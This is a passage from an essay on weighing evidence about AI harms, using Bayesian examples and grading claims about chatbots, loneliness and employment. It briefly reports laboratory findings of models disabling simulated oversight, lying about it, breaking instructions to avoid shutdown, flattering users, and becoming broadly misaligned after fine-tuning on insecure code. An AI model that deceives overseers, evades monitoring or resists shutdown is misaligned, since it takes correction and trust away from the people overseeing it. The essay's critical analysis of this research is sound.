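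Another of his examples concerns steps that an experiment leaves out. Nikolai Anitschkow showed that dietary cholesterol damages rabbits' arteries and that the same mechanism exists in people. But rats did not develop the disease, apparently because something in their bodies counteracted the cholesterol, and people might have had the same protection. A chatbot that strengthens a false belief in a laboratory may likewise have less effect outside it, where a sister or a colleague can object. Researchers therefore have to look for both the mechanism that produces an effect and anything that might counteract it.

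### How far a strong result can move a weaker claim

In an invented example, the society-level claim S is that chatbots make psychosis more common by affirming delusions. It requires a model-level claim M, that widely used chatbots affirm delusions. If M is false, S must be false. But M could easily be true without S, for instance because users ignore what the chatbot tells them. Suppose M has a 50% chance of being true if S is false, and that someone gives S a 20% chance before seeing any experiment. The starting probability of M is then

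P(M) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

An experiment on chatbots now gives a positive result. The chance of this result is 0.8 if M is true and 0.04 if M is false, so it is 20 times likelier if M is true. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of M is

P(M | result) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.04) = 0.48 / 0.496 ≈ 97%

For S, the chance of the result is 0.8 if S is true, because M is then true as well. If S is false, M is true half the time, and the chance is

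0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.42

The result is therefore only 0.8 / 0.42 ≈ 1.9 times likelier if S is true than if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it gives

P(S | result) = (0.2 × 0.8) / 0.496 ≈ 32%

The same experiment has nearly settled the claim about chatbots (M) but has raised the probability of the claim about society (S) only from 20% to 32%. Repeating it would hardly help, because even if M were certain, the probability of S would be only 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%.

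How much S gains depends on how surprising M would be if S were false.

| Chance of M if S is false | M before and after | S before and after | Likelihood ratio for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% → 89% | 20% → 63% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 60% → 97% | 20% → 32% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 92% → 99.6% | 20% → 22% | 1.1 |

In the last row, the experiment makes M almost certain but gives almost no evidence about S. Much research on models is probably closer to this row than to the first, because flattery, errors and bias are common in language models whether or not they harm society.

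A weaker study that tests S directly can change its probability more than a stronger study of a different claim. Suppose a natural experiment, such as a staggered launch, gives a result that is four times as likely if S is true as if it is false. That result alone would raise the probability of S from 20% to 50%, even though its likelihood ratio is lower than the ratio of 20 that the chatbot experiment had for its own claim.

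A negative result should carry more weight here than a positive one. If the experiment fails to find that chatbots affirm delusions, the probability of M falls from 60% to 24%, and that of S falls from 20% to 8% because S cannot be true without M. If chatbots could also raise the psychosis rate by keeping people awake, and S included that effect, a negative result would count for less.

The calculation assumes that once we know whether M is true, learning whether S is true would not change the chance of the result. This assumption can fail. Suppose the experiment finds that chatbots affirm delusions in 60% of replies, when M would have been true even at 5%. A rate that high is more likely if psychosis is rising because of chatbots, so the result supports S more than the calculation allows. A better analysis would replace "M is true" with the actual rate of affirmation.

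The starting figures are also guesses. Rothman and Greenland point out that putting a number on a prior belief lets other people see how dogmatic or open-minded the analyst is, though it does not make the belief objective. Someone who starts with S at 5% ends at about 9% after the same result, and someone who starts at 50% ends at about 66%. They still disagree about S, but both use the same likelihood ratio of 1.9, and they can argue about that ratio.

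### When nobody has done the experiment

A missing experiment counts against a claim to the extent that someone would probably have done it, and published a positive result, if the claim were true. Take a claim that starts at 50%, and an experiment that would be positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 4% of the time if it is false. If there is a 90% chance that somebody would have run and published it, the lack of any positive result has a probability of

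1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 if the claim is true

1 − 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.964 if the claim is false

The probability of the claim then falls from 50% to about 23%. If there was only a 5% chance that anyone would run the experiment, it falls only to 49%.

Model-level claims are usually easy to test by experiment. If someone claims that a popular open model gives worse medical advice to unhoused patients, they or anyone who doubts them can test this in an afternoon. If the claim has circulated for a year and nobody has produced the comparison, that is a good reason to believe it less. A claim that AI is making a whole country's citizens more alike in their opinions is different. No one can randomize the country, so we would expect no experiment whether or not the claim is true.

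User-level claims fall between these. A month-long trial of chatbots and mood is affordable, and researchers have run several. A five-year trial is possible in principle, but none could have finished yet, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022 and few researchers started one then. The lack of a finished five-year trial should therefore count for little now, but for more if there is still none in 2032.

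Evidence that a company holds is an important exception. The UN panel observes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. If a company has run an experiment on its own users and could keep a bad result private, the lack of a published result is weak evidence that the product is safe. Anyone drawing a conclusion from that lack should first find out whether the experiment exists.

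The lack of an experiment can also leave confidence in a claim low without making the claim less likely. GRADE reviewers who have only observational studies may rate the evidence low, meaning that the estimate could be well off in either direction. Readers often mistake "low-quality evidence" for "probably false". That would be a serious mistake about parachutes, which work even though no sensible person would test them against a control group.

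### Is this a double standard?

Every claim, whether about models or society, should be judged by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An economist relying on payroll records should be believed less than a machine-learning researcher who has run controls, repeated the training and fixed the questions in advance. When an experiment isn't expected, its absence shouldn't count against a claim, but the claim still needs support from other evidence. Most social claims about AI have only a little.

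Williamson similarly criticizes reviewers who insist on excellent trials in the original population and then accept weak studies as proof that the result holds elsewhere. The same fault is common in arguments about AI. Someone cites a carefully controlled experiment on a model, adds that chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and concludes that society is at risk, although the experiment's rigor does not support the step from the model to society.

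The opposite objection is that any rule of this kind favors claims that are easy to test. Experiments on models are cheap, so claims about models will get high ratings, and funders and regulators will rely on those ratings. Some evidence suggests this happens in other fields. The European Food Safety Authority had well-established procedures for animal experiments and randomized trials but little guidance on observational studies of people. According to More and colleagues, its scientists made limited use of such studies when they assessed chemicals, which is partly why the authority commissioned the new guidance.

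This objection is partly right. A rating measures confidence, which is only one of the things that matter to a decision. Suppose one claim has a 95% chance of being true and would mean harm to 1,000 people, while another has a 30% chance and would mean harm to 100,000. The expected number of people harmed is 950 in the first case and 30,000 in the second, so a government should probably worry more about the second. Williamson likewise distinguishes establishing a cause from acting as a precaution, which can be reasonable when the action has few downsides or when doing nothing could cause serious harm.

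Funders can still favor easy questions even if everyone understands this. The likelihood ratio partly helps, because it measures how much evidence an experiment could provide about a particular claim. In the example above, another test of chatbots has a ratio of at most 2, so for a funder who cares about the psychosis rate, a staggered launch with a ratio of 4 may be worth a much larger budget.

### How two international reports word the evidence

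Governments mostly read this evidence in summaries, where a verb such as "causes" or "is linked to" has to show how strong the evidence is, in place of a rating. Two recent summaries carry particular authority. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 expert contributors and covers evidence published before December 2025. The second is the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026. The United Nations (2026) describes the panel as 40 scientists and experts serving independently of governments and companies, and expects its first comprehensive report in 2027. Agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second, and the panel cites the earlier report several times.

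Bengio and colleagues report laboratory findings carefully, stating both what the models were told to do and where the result applies. They write that models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it, but that current systems do not consistently behave this way in actual use. Elsewhere they warn that such behavior may not carry over from experiments to deployment.

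The UN panel is less consistent. Its summary specifies that AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown "in laboratory settings". Later, it describes AI deception as "increasingly observed in practice" and cites models that lied and cheated to avoid shutdown, without mentioning a laboratory. A minister who read only the later passage could easily think that models do this in ordinary workplace use.

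Both groups have more trouble with social harms. The panel writes that sycophantic chatbots have "been linked to" severe mental health incidents and deaths. "Linked" could mean that a chatbot caused a death, or only that the person had been using one. The panel's fuller account rests on lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed, and on a mother's testimony to the US Congress about her son. These are serious reasons to investigate, and the testimony describes replies that no company should allow. But they are case reports, and the panel would be more exact if it said that several people died after conversations in which a chatbot encouraged them, and that courts have yet to decide whether the chatbot contributed to the deaths.

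Bengio and colleagues write that there is "no clear evidence" that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. This is accurate, and they explain that systematic studies are lacking. If the statement is quoted without that explanation, readers could mistake it for a finding that chatbots are safe.

The panel's wording also varies on elections. In one place it refers to documented cases of elections "heavily influenced" by deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes), but in its detailed account, experts disagree about whether to attribute the examples to AI interference. The strongest example is a presidential election that Romania's constitutional court annulled, where a platform's promotion of one candidate is among several disputed factors. The detailed account supports the claim that people used deepfakes in elections, but not a claim about how many votes they changed.

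The panel also writes that AI-made media are eroding the public's ability to tell real content from fake, and that this weakens the shared reality a democracy needs. But in its list of evidence gaps, which comes near the end where fewer people will read it, the panel concedes that the path from individual interactions to such effects on society "remains poorly understood". The second statement better reflects the evidence, which consists mostly of trials with individuals and counts of fake content.

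Bengio and colleagues write in their discussion that studies in Denmark and the United States found "no discernible relationship" between AI and overall employment, but their summary describes this as evidence of "no effect". The summary's wording is justified only if the studies found no relationship because there is none. They could also have missed an effect because it was too small to detect or because AI affects everyone alike.

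The panel makes a different mistake with the same research when it treats the contrast between a 15% relative decline among young exposed workers in the United States and near-zero effects in Denmark as evidence that institutions change what AI does. The US study compared occupations, while the Danish study compared adopters with non-adopters, so the contrast cannot show that the countries differ.

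Finally, summaries can leave out half of a mixed result. In their full discussion, Bengio and colleagues report that some studies link heavy use of AI companions to loneliness, others found less loneliness, and one found no measurable effect on social health. Their executive summary mentions only that a small share of users show increased loneliness. It also says that reliance on AI "can weaken" critical thinking. The evidence for this includes a survey of 666 people who rated their own habits, and a study in which clinicians became 6% worse at finding tumors unaided after three months with AI. The clinician study is better evidence, but it measured a narrower skill than critical thinking.

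The two groups usually state the setting of a laboratory finding but rarely state the study design behind a social one. Adding a short phrase such as "in case reports" or "in a comparison of occupations" would let readers apply the same caution to both.

### Three claims graded

The table takes the closest experiment to each of three well-known claims and asks the four questions of it.

| Claim | Closest experiment | Exposure | Outcome | Unit | Setting |
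|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training causes broad misalignment | Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code | Matches | Matches | Matches | Partly, since the training data are artificial |
| Chatbot use worsens loneliness | Two weeks without AI (Zhao and colleagues) | Matches in reverse | Matches | Matches for users | Partly, since only willing people took part |
| AI has reduced young workers' employment | Trials that give developers AI tools (Cui and colleagues) | Partly | Does not match | Does not match | Partly |

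**Narrow training causes broad misalignment.** The rating should be high for GPT-4o, because several teams have produced the effect and their controls rule out the main rival explanations. The claim is false as a general rule about language models, because most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested did not show the effect reliably. Anyone with a modest budget can run the test on an open model, so a claim that a new one has this weakness deserves little belief until someone has tested it.

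The rating should be very low for the further claim that such training harms the public. Human mistakes in training data had almost no effect, and nobody has counted how many companies train on anything worse. Bengio and colleagues describe a finding that is closer to ordinary business. Models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well as other models on standard tests. A company could easily train a companion chatbot this way without bad intent. But these errors are a different outcome from the hostility and deception in the insecure-code experiments, so the finding supports a related claim rather than this one.

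**Chatbot use worsens loneliness.** This claim needs a comparison before anyone can rate it. If the comparison is two weeks without AI, the rating starts at high because the evidence comes from a randomized trial. It should drop one level for bias, because more people dropped out of one group than the other and everyone knew which group they were in. More and colleagues warn that knowing this can change both who drops out and how people behave. The rating should drop another level for imprecision, because the interval runs from almost nothing to 0.19 standard deviations. The evidence for a small harm to regular ChatGPT users would therefore be rated low.

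Chatbots seem to relieve loneliness more in the short term than sitting alone with a video or a journal does. The UN panel equates this relief with that of human company, which is too generous given the trial in which daily texts with another person helped more. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports, with a moderate rating, the claim that making a chatbot warmer has at most a small average effect on people's social health over a month. None of these trials followed the friends whom users might otherwise have called, so the rating for claims about loneliness in a whole society is very low.

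**AI has reduced young workers' employment.** No experiment has measured AI's effect on young workers' employment, so the evidence starts at low, or starts at high and loses two levels for confounding. Nothing raises the rating, because an employment ratio of 0.81 is far from a large effect by GRADE's standard and the dose-response evidence is mixed. The rating should be low for the claim that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in the United States. It should be very low for any claim that AI caused a particular share of the 19% shortfall, since education alone could account for half of the gap between the most and least exposed workers.

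A claim with a low rating can still be somewhat more likely than not, and there are reasons to think this one is. The gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked, and it is largest where people ask AI to do whole tasks. Trials also show that AI speeds up work that firms often give to junior staff, which suggests a possible mechanism. The main evidence against the claim is that Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut young workers more than other workplaces did.

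The lack of an experiment should hardly count against this claim, because running one would require the cooperation of many employers for years. A single large employer that plans to introduce AI office by office could still run part of it by randomizing the order and counting how many junior staff each office hires over the next two years. That would show whether AI reduces junior hiring within the firm, but not whether the people the firm turned away found work elsewhere.
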